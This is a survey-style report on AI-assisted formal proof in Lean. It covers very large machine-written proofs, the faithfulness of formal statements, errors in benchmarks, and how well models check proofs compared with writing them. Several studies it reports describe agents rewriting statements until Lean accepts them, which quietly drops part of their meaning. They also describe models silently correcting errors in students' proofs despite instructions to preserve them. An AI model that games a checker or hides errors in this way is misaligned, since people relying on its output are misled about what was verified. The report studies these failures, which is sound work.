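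Such translation became much easier during 2026. In February Mitchell Taylor and a colleague began using language models to formalise their own papers, and within a month they had two in Lean, although the code was very poor. Taylor (2026) reports in *Lean for the working mathematician* that by November more than a dozen people in their field had done the same. Taylor had taken about ten hours of classes in Lean, which was enough to check that the models had formalised the papers correctly. A mathematician can therefore learn to read the important parts of a formal proof much faster than they can learn to write one by hand.

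### Proofs of millions of lines

The formal proofs of autumn 2026 are much larger. On 4 September, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) announced a Lean proof of more than 13 million lines, including 29,500 intermediate theorems. Claude wrote it in 11 days, largely on its own. By comparison, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres has about 500,000 lines and took a team of people about 20 work-years. Buzzard has £1 million and five years for his own project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, though it has other aims too, such as adding to Mathlib and explaining the modern proof to people.

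Buzzard ran out of memory when he tried to check the proof on his own machine, and could compile the code only after Anthropic lent him one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He reports in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that compilation took nearly 20 times as long as for Mathlib, although the proof has only about five times as many lines. He then ran Comparator, and the proof passed.

In October the company Axiom Math announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose published proof spans thousands of pages. Mathematicians use groups to describe symmetry, and the theorem lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. Just stating the theorem formally takes about 5,600 lines of definitions. As of mid-November, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the exceptional groups on the list.

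On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had obtained with Claude. According to *AI is turning math into a science* (Cutts, 2026), he released a four-page summary and 17 million lines of Lean. He withheld the AI's 250,000-page written draft as unfit to publish. Cutts estimates that reading the Lean code would take one person more than 13 working years. Independent mathematicians and Lean's developers verified the proof with checkers that included con-leche.

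Lean's check matters much more for the Riemann hypothesis than for Fermat's Last Theorem. Buzzard was already 99.9% sure that the known proof of Fermat's theorem was right, so he learned almost nothing from the formal version about whether the theorem is true. Nobody had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis before, and the formal one is too long for anyone to read, so confidence that it is correct depends on the statement and the checkers.

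Some mathematicians find that unsatisfying. Jordan Ellenberg had said a year earlier that a huge Lean proof of the hypothesis wouldn't count as a proof for him, because the purpose of a proof is to produce understanding. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman accepts that theorems verified in Lean are true but calls that belief essentially an appeal to authority. Both objections are about what a reader learns from the proof, and neither gives a reason to doubt the result.

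The size of these proofs also makes them harder for external checkers to handle. De Moura warned in October that the existing method for external checkers doesn't scale to the largest projects, one of which exceeds 50 million lines. He wants smaller export files and checkers that recheck only what has changed. The 17 million lines of the Riemann proof were evidently still manageable a month later, but larger proofs may not be.

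### OpenAI's 722 papers

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers with new results from many areas of mathematics. According to Friedman's essay, OpenAI's models had worked for an average of three hours on each result. Buzzard estimates that about 45% of the papers came with Lean code. By 12 November OpenAI had withdrawn three papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code.

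Three papers with errors are too few to conclude that Lean kept errors out of the papers with code. If the code made no difference and the three errors were independent, the chance that all three papers would fall among the 55% without code is 0.55³, or about 17%. If one sign error affected all three papers, they count as a single event, and the chance is 55%.

The groups also differ in other ways. OpenAI seems to have published before it had finished formalising everything, so the papers with code may be the ones that were easier to formalise, because their arguments were shorter or Mathlib covers their fields well. If trying to formalise a paper exposed a fatal error, OpenAI may have dropped the paper, and nobody can count the errors that Lean prevented in this way. Readers may also have looked harder for mistakes in the papers without code, and five weeks is a short time to find the errors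 in 722 papers.

A paper that comes with Lean code isn't necessarily verified either. Buzzard counts 290 theorems with code, and for about 38 of them (13%) the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the accompanying code proves only one of its corollaries, and OpenAI never said otherwise. Even when the code includes the main theorem, the written argument can be wrong, because an AI may change it while translating it into Lean. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) makes this argument about another of OpenAI's proofs. Buzzard had no reason to expect the rest of the code to fail his four tests, but for many of the papers nobody had yet run all four.

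To measure fairly how many errors formalisation removes, researchers could formalise a random half of a large set of finished papers. Experts would then referee all the papers without knowing which had been formalised, and the researchers would compare the number of errors in the two halves.

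## Checking that the Lean statement says what was meant

Lean's kernel cannot interpret ordinary language, so someone has to translate a mathematician's sentence into a formal statement. The formal statement is faithful if it means the same as the original. Even a kernel with no bugs will accept a correct proof of an unfaithful statement, so people or language models have to judge faithfulness.

### Three versions of one problem

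The example at the start of this report was to find the least value of x + 1/x for x > 0. Here are three attempts to state the answer in Lean, all of which compile with "sorry" in place of the proof.

```lean
import Mathlib

theorem inequality_only (x : ℝ) (hx : 0 < x) : x + 1 / x ≥ 2 := by sorry

theorem no_assumption (x : ℝ) : x + 1 / x ≥ 2 := by sorry

theorem least_value :
    IsLeast {y : ℝ | ∃ x : ℝ, 0 < x ∧ y = x + 1 / x} 2 := by sorry
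```

Only least_value is faithful. The braces denote the set of all values that x + 1/x takes for positive x, and IsLeast means that 2 belongs to this set and nothing in it is smaller. The theorem inequality_only, from the previous section, doesn't include the claim that 2 belongs to the set, so it would still be true with 1 in place of 2.

The theorem no_assumption fails at x = 0 as well as for negative x. On paper, 1/0 has no value, and a reader would exclude that case without comment. In Lean, division has to return a number for every input, and Mathlib sets 1/0 to 0. If a translator wrote 0 ≤ x instead of 0 < x in least_value, the expression would equal 0 at x = 0, and Lean would accept a proof that the least value is 0.

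A false statement is usually noticed, because every attempt to prove it fails. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous, because its proof is accepted and nobody has a reason to look again. *The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) gives an example from analysis, the theorem that a continuous function f on a compact set K attains its maximum, meaning that there is an x in K such that f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in K. If the translator forgets to require that K is nonempty, the statement is false, because an empty set contains no x. If the translator swaps the order of the quantifiers, so that for every y there is an x with f(y) ≤ f(x), the statement is trivial, because x can be y.

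In a pilot study of graduate-level analysis, 19% of the formal statements differed in meaning from the originals. The study describes the system that wrote the statements only as "state-of-the-art", so the figure is a poor guide to how often any particular model makes such errors.

### How often compiling statements are wrong

In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) measured how much the share of Lean translations that compile overstates the share that are faithful. They had eight systems translate 227 statements from four university textbooks into Lean. There was no answer key, because the books contain no Lean code and a statement can have several faithful translations. The researchers therefore accepted a translation if it compiled and both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated its faithfulness at least 9 out of 10.

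To validate the test, they had Aristotle translate 60 randomly chosen statements, and three people judged the results independently. One translation was missing. On the other 59, the test agreed with the majority of the reviewers 54 times, or 91.5%:

| Result of the test | Reviewers: faithful | Reviewers: unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 44 | 2 |
| Compiled, but rejected by the two models | 3 | 4 |
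| Did not compile | 0 | 6 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the test rarely accepts an unfaithful translation. However, of Aristotle's translations that compiled, only six were unfaithful, and the test accepted two of them. Six cases are too few to estimate a false acceptance rate. The reviewers also split two to one on one of the accepted translations, disagreeing over whether a property that Lean automatically attaches to an object counts as stated.

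For all eight systems, more translations compiled than passed the test. The difference was largest for an agent built from GPT-5.2, which could request drafts from a specialised model, search Mathlib and read Lean's error messages. Its translations compiled for 198 of the 227 statements (87.2%) and passed for 131 (57.7%). Three people then reviewed the 67 translations that compiled but failed the test. A majority found real errors in 54 of them and judged the other 13 faithful.

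An expert checked 70 of the 131 accepted translations and found three errors, which suggests about six in the full set. In total, about 60 of the agent's 198 translations that compiled, or 30%, did not match the textbook's meaning.

One of the confirmed errors involves a convention like 1/0 = 0. The textbook states that a nonempty set of n × n matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets both conditions but does not contain the identity. The reviewers gave this translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10, so even a person looking for errors can miss one like this.

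Lean's error messages caused most of the gap. Without any tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 translations that compiled, and 45 of them passed. With error messages as its only tool, it produced 203 that compiled, and 127 of them passed, so the number that compiled but failed rose from 9 to 76. The agent rewrites a translation until Lean accepts it, and a rewrite can remove part of the meaning along with the error. A long run is a sign that the translation may be wrong. When the agent could read error messages, 82.9% of translations from runs of one or two steps passed the test, but only 11.5% of those from runs of 19 to 24 steps did. Harder statements probably also take more steps, so rewriting may not be the only cause of the lower pass rate.

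Newer models do much better, even in a single attempt without tools. GPT-5.2, the only judge, accepted translations for 83% of the statements from both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 21% from GPT-5.2 itself. Most of its rejections of the newer models' translations also seem undeserved. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed the 54 rejected translations that had compiled and found only four translation errors. They attributed the other 50 rejections to mistakes by GPT-5.2, faults in the textbook statements, or both.

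In this review, Opus 5.5 judged some of its own work, and the same procedure missed about one error in six on translations that people had labelled. Nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, so the newer models' true error rates are unknown. The textbooks are public, so the models may have seen them in training.

Rejections mean less as translators improve, for the same reason that an accepted proof means little when most candidates are wrong. Suppose a share e of the compiling translations is unfaithful, and the judge accepts a share m of the unfaithful ones and rejects a share f of the faithful ones. Then the share of rejections that are real errors is

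e(1 − m)/(e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f).

If a check misses 10% of unfaithful translations and wrongly rejects 10% of faithful ones, then 79% of its rejections are real errors when 30% of the translations are unfaithful, but only 8% are when 1% of the translations are unfaithful.

### Errors in the standard Lean benchmarks

Unfaithful statements also distort the scores of systems that write Lean proofs. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audited five widely used sets of Lean problems and their modified copies, about 10,000 problems in total. Programs that look for suspicious patterns, such as division by a quantity that could be zero, produced 4,833 findings. Most are only warnings, but 398 come with mechanical proof of a fault, such as a counterexample.

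These counts do not give an error rate, because copies of the same problem count separately and one problem can have several findings. About half of the 398 proven faults are unsound axioms in one dataset, ProverBench. A person has to read the statements to find other faults. For example, one original problem requires a proof of an inequality and the cases where equality holds, but the Lean version contains only the inequality, the same omission as in inequality_only.

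Faulty statements can lower a prover's score or raise it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 problems with proven faults and tested two provers on both versions. Neither prover solved any of the faulty versions, which were impossible to prove. After correction, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two. Statements that are too weak raise scores instead. When the researchers replaced weak statements in the ProofNet benchmark with stronger, corrected ones, the provers' scores fell.

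The same kind of error can affect open problems. Aristotle solved a formal version of Erdős Problem 124 that was weaker than the question Erdős intended, and nobody noticed the difference until Aristotle found a trivial proof. An unexpectedly easy proof of a hard problem is therefore a good reason to reread the statement.

### Translations that repair the proof

Formalization can also help check a proof written in ordinary language. A model translates each step into Lean, and a step that Lean can disprove contains an error. This works only if the model preserves the proof's mistakes, but many models correct them.

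Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026), in *LeanSide*, observed this in a system that they built for a university course in linear algebra. Students write proofs in ordinary language. Models divide each proof into small steps, translate every step into a Lean statement, and only then try to prove it. The interface also translates the Lean statements back into words, so that students can see how the system interpreted them. In 23 study sessions the students submitted 137 proofs, and experts compared each step with its Lean version:

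| Student's step | Number of steps | Unfaithful translations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1,038 | 18 | 1.7% |
| Incorrect | 117 | 22 | 18.8% |

About 97% of translations were faithful, but the failure rate was 11 times as high for incorrect steps, the ones the system is supposed to catch.

In 12 cases a student had made a small slip, such as leaving out a transpose, that left two matrices with incompatible dimensions. Lean cannot express the product of such matrices, so the translation did not compile, and the model fixed it by correcting the student's mistake, although its prompt had told it to preserve mistakes. The system could instead report the failure to compile as a possible mistake by the student, but it would need a way to tell such mistakes from translation errors.

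The students were fairly good at noticing bad translations, agreeing with the experts on 83% of the unfaithful steps. But the researchers asked them about each translation, and students working alone would probably notice fewer.

Gui, Yang and Shi (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, measured silent repair by making small changes to written proofs. If a proof derives 2x = 14 from 2x + 3 = 17, for instance, they might change 14 to 16. A faithful translation keeps the 16, while one that restores the 14 hides the error. In other proofs they deleted the justification for a step. A faithful translation then leaves the claim unproved. The table shows how often four of the seven models kept the change in one set of competition problems, leaving out translations that the judge could not classify:

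| Model | Changed number | Changed symbol | Deleted justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1% | 8.3% | 21.4% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 10.1% | 2.6% | 37.1% |
| ProofBridge | 39.4% | 44.9% | 13.6% |
| ProofFlow | 32.6% | 27.0% | 28.6% |

Even ProofBridge and ProofFlow, which were designed to translate proofs, usually restored the original proof instead of translating the altered one. For example, one altered proof had a step rewriting 4 as 5², but ProofBridge wrote 4 = 2².

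Some models also undid changes to the theorem itself. On the same problems, ProofBridge kept about 80% of the changes to numbers and symbols in the statement, while Gemini 3.1 Pro kept about 23%. When asked to formalize an unusual variant of a known problem, such a model may formalize the known problem instead.

Most of the models tested were small, and the prompts asked for Lean code that compiles, which may encourage models to repair errors. Gui and colleagues suggest that prompts or training that reward preserving errors could help. The repairs in LeanSide show that instructing a model to preserve errors is not always enough.

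### Checking the translation before using Lean's verdict

*FaithSieve* counts a result from Lean as evidence only if the translation passes a faithfulness check. It first divides the written proof into small inferences, because a strong prover could otherwise avoid an error in the proof by reaching the conclusion another way. If a proof derives b from a and then c from b, a Lean proof that a implies c does not show that either step is valid.

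A model then picks out suspicious inferences and translates them into Lean. Another check scores each translation from 0 to 1 on its premises, its conclusion and its overall meaning, and combines the three scores:

faithfulness = √(premises × conclusion) × overall meaning.

Because the scores are multiplied, accurate premises cannot make up for a conclusion that scores zero. If the product is too low, the model revises the translation. Once a translation passes, the system tries to prove either the claim or its negation. If it proves neither, that counts as no evidence for or against the claim.

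In one example, a proof uses the equations 12a − 2b = 20 and 9a + b = 14 to conclude that a = 4/3. Lean verified a formal theorem that correctly states that a is not 4/3. The paper's explanation, which Lean did not check, gives the true value as 4/5, but the equations give 8/5.

The table gives results for GPT-5.4 on the 350 olympiad proofs mentioned earlier. A verdict is correct if it accepts a sound proof or names the first wrong step of a flawed one:

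| Method | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 reads the proof directly | 72.3% |
| FaithSieve | 81.4% |
| FaithSieve with its faithfulness check loosened | 70.9% |

With the check loosened, the whole procedure did no better than reading the proof without Lean. The full version scored higher than direct reading because it wrongly rejected 19 fewer sound proofs and named the right step in 13 more flawed ones, but it did not catch more flawed proofs. In a separate measurement on 50 problems, it used about 137 times as many tokens as direct reading.

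The faithfulness check makes many mistakes. Experts reviewed 135 translations and found that the check had accepted 105 of the 115 faithful ones but also 13 of the 20 unfaithful ones. The share of faithful translations was therefore 89% among accepted translations, up only slightly from 85% among all of them. Such a weak filter seems unlikely to improve the verdicts by ten percentage points, though 20 unfaithful translations are too few to measure well how often the check wrongly accepts them.

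### Reading the statement instead of the proof

Once Lean has accepted a proof, someone still has to read the statement and the definitions it uses. For Fermat's Last Theorem, this means reading one sentence instead of 13 million lines of proof: if n is greater than 2, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. Reading is easy in cases like this, where the original is unambiguous and the formal version uses only familiar definitions that many people have already tested.

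Checking a Lean statement is much harder when it depends on thousands of lines of new definitions, as in the classification of finite simple groups. A mistake in one definition can change the theorem without causing an error in Lean. Readers can test a definition by proving simple facts that should follow from it. In the x + 1/x example, they could check whether the statement implies that x + 1/x equals exactly 2 for some positive x. This follows immediately from least_value, but inequality_only does not help prove it.

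Mohammad and Sheikh automate this kind of test. A model generates claims that should follow from the original statement or imply it, and Lean checks whether the same implications hold for the formal version. On deliberately altered statements, the method found 89.6% of the errors, while a model judge found 63.3%. Each wrongly flagged 3% of the faithful statements. The method is flawed in principle because any true theorem implies every other, since a prover can ignore the assumption and prove the conclusion directly. The test works only because each query is limited to 30 seconds, which is too short to prove most claims from scratch.

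A reader also needs to know the mathematics well enough to tell which differences matter, and even researchers who study faithfulness get this wrong. Ammanamanchi and colleagues criticise a Lean statement for leaving out the condition that a vector space has finite dimension, which they say the theorem needs. The theorem holds without it, because Lean includes the axiom of choice, which gives every subspace a complement. Mohammad and Sheikh make the opposite mistake, treating a change that makes a statement false as a mere difference of convention. The original says that a group homomorphism with trivial kernel is injective, and the new version replaces groups with monoids, which need not have inverses. The map that adds two non-negative whole numbers is a counterexample. Its kernel is trivial, since it sends only (0, 0) to 0, but it is not injective, since it sends both (1, 0) and (0, 1)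 to 1.

A theorem's wording alone does not always settle what its author meant. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) discusses a textbook theorem about a vector space V. An earlier page of the book explains that its vector spaces can be real or complex, but the Lean version in ProofNet covers only complex ones. This version passed as correct until experts revising ProofNet found the error.

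Language models can help with this reading if they have the context. Feng and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra 460 pairs of original and formal statements, together with the relevant definitions and passages from the source. Its verdicts on whether the two matched had a balanced accuracy of 93.1%, but it found every defect in only 34.3% of the unfaithful statements. Someone who fixes the defects it reports should therefore check the statement again.

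Astra was much worse at detecting when it lacked information. The researchers removed the surrounding text from 85 pairs so that the original statement had more than one reasonable meaning. Astra identified the ambiguity only 28.2% of the time, and otherwise usually gave a definite verdict based on one meaning. With the missing text supplied, it judged both meanings correctly in 96.9% of cases. If no such text exists, only the author of the original statement can decide which meaning the Lean version should have.

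## Comparing how well models prove with how well they check

If checking a proof takes less skill than writing one, a model can improve its own work by filtering out bad proofs, and a cheap model can supervise an expensive one. Researchers have three main ways to test whether checking is easier, and each measures something different.

Researchers can have models solve problems and then judge solutions to the same problems. Pandit and colleagues did this with the steps in Hard2Verify, but solve rates and verification rates have different chance levels, so comparing them directly shows little. Ranking several models on both tasks avoids this problem because rankings can be compared without a common scale. The rankings show whether good provers also tend to be good checkers, but not which task is easier.

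They can also measure selection gain, the rise in accuracy from filtering a model's answers using its own judgements or another model's. Measuring this gain directly tests whether the judgements are useful.

Finally, they can look for the weakest model that can check a strong model's work. This is closest to the choice a developer faces, but the result depends on how many mistakes the developer can tolerate.

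### Selection gain

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines selection gain precisely and calls it the generation–verification gap. Despite that name, selection gain measures the benefit of checking rather than the difference between a model's skill at generating and its skill at checking.

Take a solver f and a verifier g. The verifier scores each of the solver's answers to a problem, and answers with better scores get more weight. In the simplest version, accepted answers keep their weight and rejected answers get none. If A(f) is the solver's accuracy and A(f, g) is its accuracy after this reweighting, then

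gap(f, g) = A(f, g) − A(f).

When f and g are the same model, the gap is what the model gains from its own judgements.

Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 answers right. Here is what two different verifiers would do:

| Verifier | Correct answers kept | Wrong answers kept | Accuracy after filtering | Selection gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPR 0.9, false acceptance rate 0.3 | 36 of 40 | 18 of 60 | 67% | 27 points |
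| TPR 0.95, false acceptance rate 0.9 | 38 of 40 | 54 of 60 | 41% | 1 point |

The verifier with the higher TPR removes so few wrong answers that filtering is almost useless. In general, if a share p of the answers is correct, b is the false acceptance rate and J is Youden's J (TPR − b), then

selection gain = p(1 − p)J/(b + pJ).

A model that is already 99% accurate can gain at most one point. Song and colleagues therefore also use a relative gap, which divides the gain on each problem by the largest gain possible, 1 − p. For the better verifier in the table, the unrounded gain is 26.7 points, so the relative gap is 26.7/60, or 44%.

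Both numbers depend on the solver as well as the verifier. If the same verifier judged a model that was right 90% of the time, accuracy would rise to 96%. The gain would fall from 27 points to 6, while the relative gain would rise from 44% to 64%, with no change in the verifier's error rates. A trend in either number is therefore weak evidence of a trend in checking skill.

### Selection gain and model size

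Song and colleagues tested open Qwen, Llama and Yi models without instruction training. Each model wrote 128 answers to every problem in a grade-school set and a competition set, then judged its own answers. The smallest models, such as Qwen-1.5 0.5B, solved some of the problems, but nearly every way of asking for a judgement gave them no gain. When models reasoned before giving a score from 1 to 10, the relative gap rose steadily with pre-training computation, but the absolute gap showed no such trend. Higher accuracy alone could produce part of the relative trend, as the example above shows.

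They also paired different models as solver and verifier. For a given solver, larger verifiers gave larger gains, and for a given verifier, gains were smaller with stronger solvers. Using a small model to filter a large model's answers did not always help.

A task that is easy to check in theory can still be hard for a model to check. A completed 4 × 4 sudoku is quick to check against the rules, but only the largest models gained from checking their own solutions. Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and filtering its solutions by its own checks added 17 points, while the versions with up to 7 billion parameters gained nothing. On trivia questions even the 72B model gained less than one point, probably because checking an answer requires the same fact as producing it.

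These models are now old, but Qi, Baby and colleagues found a similar effect of size in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (June 2026). They trained Google's Gemma 3 models on the models' own judgements of logic puzzles in which some people always tell the truth, the others always lie, and the solver must work out who is who. One round of training raised the 1B model's accuracy only from 7.8% to 8.4%, but the 4B model's from 31.0% to 40.7%. Training with the true answers took the 4B model to 46.6%. The 12B model, which also revised its answers in response to its own criticism, reached 52.8%, close to the 53.6% it reached with true answers.

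In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine benchmarks and found that strong reasoning models, such as Qwen3, gained almost nothing from judging their own answers. They gained more from judging answers from other models in their family, and most from judging answers from other families. These results seem to contradict the idea that self-checking improves with scale. Lu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models already check their work while solving, so another check adds little. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions but 1% to 2% of those by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

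The explanation is plausible, but measuring absolute gains exaggerates the contrast, because a strong model's own answers leave little room for improvement. When such a model judges answers from other model families, most of the solvers are weaker, so the gains would be larger even if it judged its own work equally well.

Their measure also pools all the problems before subtracting the solver's accuracy from the verifier's precision. Suppose a model always solves one problem and never solves another. A verifier that accepts every answer to the first and none to the second has a precision of 100%, so the measured gain is 50 points, but choosing among the answers can't help with either problem. Song and colleagues' definition avoids this by reweighting answers within each problem. Even so, the pooled measure predicted how much resampling helped across 144 pairs of models.

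### AdvancedMathBench

The studies of selection gain used questions with short answers or puzzles that a program can mark. *AdvancedMathBench*, from July 2026, tests whether models can write and check proofs in university mathematics.

The writing test has 245 problems. 200 are at undergraduate level, from course exams and textbooks, and 45 are at doctoral level, mostly from qualifying exams, graduate textbooks and a student contest. For the checking test, experts judged 888 model-written proofs. They read each proof to the end because the first error is often minor. They distinguished fatal errors, which invalidate the whole argument, from recoverable errors, such as a slip in notation, which need only a small correction or an added justification.

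Both tests are harder than a random sample would be. The researchers had Intern-S2-Preview-35B judge candidate proofs repeatedly, then favoured the problems and proofs on which its verdicts varied.

A checker must give a verdict and explain it. GPT-OSS-120B then compares the explanation with the experts' notes. Its judgments on this task matched those of human experts 96.7% of the time. The last column of the table below scores both the verdict and the explanation. All figures are percentages.

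| Model | Undergraduate proofs | Doctoral proofs | Correct proofs accepted | Wrong proofs rejected | Balanced F1, verdict | Balanced F1, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, extra-high reasoning | 64.5 | 48.9 | 78.9 | 73.3 | 76.0 | 64.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.0 | 40.0 | 96.4 | 37.9 | 54.4 | 51.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0 | 40.0 | 78.1 | 70.6 | 74.1 | 65.1 |
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 53.3 | 46.1 | 78.4 | 73.8 | 76.0 | 63.6 |
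| GPT-5.2 | 53.0 | 26.7 | 66.9 | 65.0 | 65.9 | 57.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 48.0 | 20.0 | 80.8 | 63.1 | 70.9 | 62.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.5 | 17.8 | 94.0 | 49.0 | 64.4 | 55.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.5 | 28.9 | 82.5 | 66.9 | 73.9 | 63.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 40.0 | 33.5 | 91.5 | 55.2 | 68.9 | 58.5 |
| Intern-S2-Preview-35B | 27.0 | 16.7 | 95.2 | 38.7 | 55.0 | 46.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.5 | 2.2 | 95.2 | 38.7 | 55.0 | 47.9 |

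Claude Opus 4.8 ranked second at writing undergraduate proofs, yet it accepted 62% of the wrong proofs it checked. GLM-5.2 wrote fewer valid proofs but was a much better checker.

The researchers also classified the mistakes two models made when checking proofs. GPT-5.5 accepted 112 wrong proofs and rejected 95 valid ones, 94 of them because it was too strict, for example about steps that mathematicians conventionally leave out. Intern-S2-Preview-35B rejected only 17 valid proofs but accepted 251 wrong ones.

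Most of the errors that GPT-5.5 missed were faults of reasoning (66%) or of structure (22%), such as an incomplete argument. In its own failed proofs, those shares were only 28% and 2%. *AdvancedMathBench* concludes that a model that can avoid an error can't necessarily detect it. The comparison is only suggestive, however, because it doesn't account for how common each kind of error was in the proofs that GPT-5.5 checked. If most of the wrong proofs contained faults of reasoning, most of the missed errors would be faults of reasoning too.

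### Strict and lenient provers

The two tests share 31 doctoral-level problems, for which the checking test has 91 proofs. The published rates imply that 46 of these proofs are valid. On this matched set, the rank correlation between writing valid proofs and rejecting wrong ones was 0.784 across the 11 entries. Between writing proofs and balanced F1 it was only 0.214. The table shows six of the entries, with explanations counted:

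| Model | Valid proofs written | Correct proofs accepted | Wrong proofs rejected | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, extra-high reasoning | 62.1% | 53.3% | 63.7% | 58.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.8% | 96.5% | 47.2% | 63.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48.7% | 68.5% | 63.0% | 65.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 99.5% | 41.4% | 58.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 36.0% | 81.5% | 58.5% | 68.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 5.7% | 95.9% | 32.5% | 48.5 |

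GPT-5.5 was the best at writing proofs and at rejecting wrong ones, but it also rejected nearly half of the valid proofs. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted almost every valid proof but properly rejected only 41% of the wrong ones, and its balanced F1 was about the same as GPT-5.5's. Strong provers were often too strict when checking and weaker ones too lenient, so their overall scores were close. Claude Opus 4.8 was an exception, as it was a strong prover but a lenient checker.

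The weak correlation between proving scores and balanced F1 depends heavily on which models are included. Leaving out both GPT-5.5 entries, one for each reasoning setting, raises it to 0.61, while leaving out the two weakest provers lowers it to −0.44. The correlation with rejecting wrong proofs is steadier, at 0.64 and 0.60 in the same two cases. On the full tests, undergraduate proving scores and balanced F1 have a rank correlation of 0.60. *AdvancedMathBench* therefore gives fairly good evidence that strong provers catch more errors, but little evidence that proving skill is unrelated to overall checking skill.

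Another weakness of the proving scores is that they come from a verifier the researchers trained themselves. It accepted 79% of the correct proofs and 15% of the wrong ones in a held-out sample of 94. If it accepted 15% of every model's wrong proofs, no model could score below 15%, but GPT-OSS-120B scored 2.2% on the doctoral problems. The verifier's error rate must therefore differ between models or problems, which could affect the ranking of the provers.

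### Training a weak prover to check

The researchers built this verifier from Intern-S2-Preview-35B, one of the weakest provers in the study. Experts marked about 2,000 proofs for training. Most of the difficult ones were wrong, which risked teaching the model to reject too much, so the researchers added about 1,200 repaired proofs. Models revised wrong proofs using the experts' suggestions, and strong models checked the results. The verifier reads each proof eight times and accepts it only if it judges the proof correct every time, a form of pessimistic verification.

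The table shows the effect of each addition on the 94 held-out proofs, counting only the verdicts:

| Version | Correct proofs accepted | Wrong proofs rejected | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.1% | 51.6% | 61.5 |
| Trained on verdicts alone | 65.5% | 67.3% | 66.4 |
| Trained on verdicts and explanations | 66.1% | 72.1% | 69.0 |
| More expert-marked proofs | 56.8% | 79.8% | 66.4 |
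| Repaired proofs | 81.4% | 77.0% | 79.1 |
| Eight passes | 79.4% | 85.0% | 82.1 |
| GPT-5.5, without this training | 63.2% | 80.0% | 70.6 |

The repaired proofs gave the largest improvement, 12.7 points, by correcting the tendency to reject valid work. Even without the eight passes, the trained verifier scored higher than GPT-5.5, which writes more than twice as many valid proofs as the model the verifier started from. However, the training data included other proofs of the benchmark's problems, so the verifier may have learned things that only help on those problems.

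In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B. They trained one to solve problems, rewarding correct final answers, and the other to find errors in proofs. The steps of these proofs were written both in words and in Lean, so Lean could supply most of the labels, and none came from humans.

| Checker | Every step labelled correctly, LeanPRM-Bench | Balanced accuracy, IMO-GradingBench |
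|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 48.2% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained to solve | 48.3% | 52.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained to check | 74.7% | 66.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 78.3% | 85.4% |

Practice at solving did not improve checking, though the run may have added little solving skill, because its accuracy changed little during the second half. Practice at checking helped a lot and brought the small model close to Claude Fable 5.1 on LeanPRM-Bench, but that benchmark uses the same kind of proof and labelling rules as the training data. On olympiad proofs marked by experts, the small model was still 19 points behind.

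### How small a checker can be

In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), Naik, Shabadi and colleagues tried to get better judgements from small models without training them. In April they compared GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with four smaller open models: GPT-OSS at 20 and 120 billion parameters, and Qwen3.5 at 35 and 122 billion. The models judged expert-marked olympiad proofs without a reference solution or marking scheme. Only a proof with full marks counted as correct.

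Average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro at its low reasoning setting. Naik and colleagues asked for each verdict three times. The small models were less consistent, and their share of proofs with three identical verdicts was up to 25 percentage points lower than that of the large models.

Nearly all of the difference in accuracy came from false acceptances, which Naik and colleagues call "false negatives". The small models accepted wrong proofs 13.3 points more often on average, but their rate of wrongly rejecting correct proofs differed by only 1.1 points. Sometimes they repeated a proof's mistake and declared the proof valid. At other times they supplied a missing argument themselves and credited it to the proof.

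The prompt could matter more than the model. A strict step-by-step prompt made models reject many correct proofs and lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3 points.

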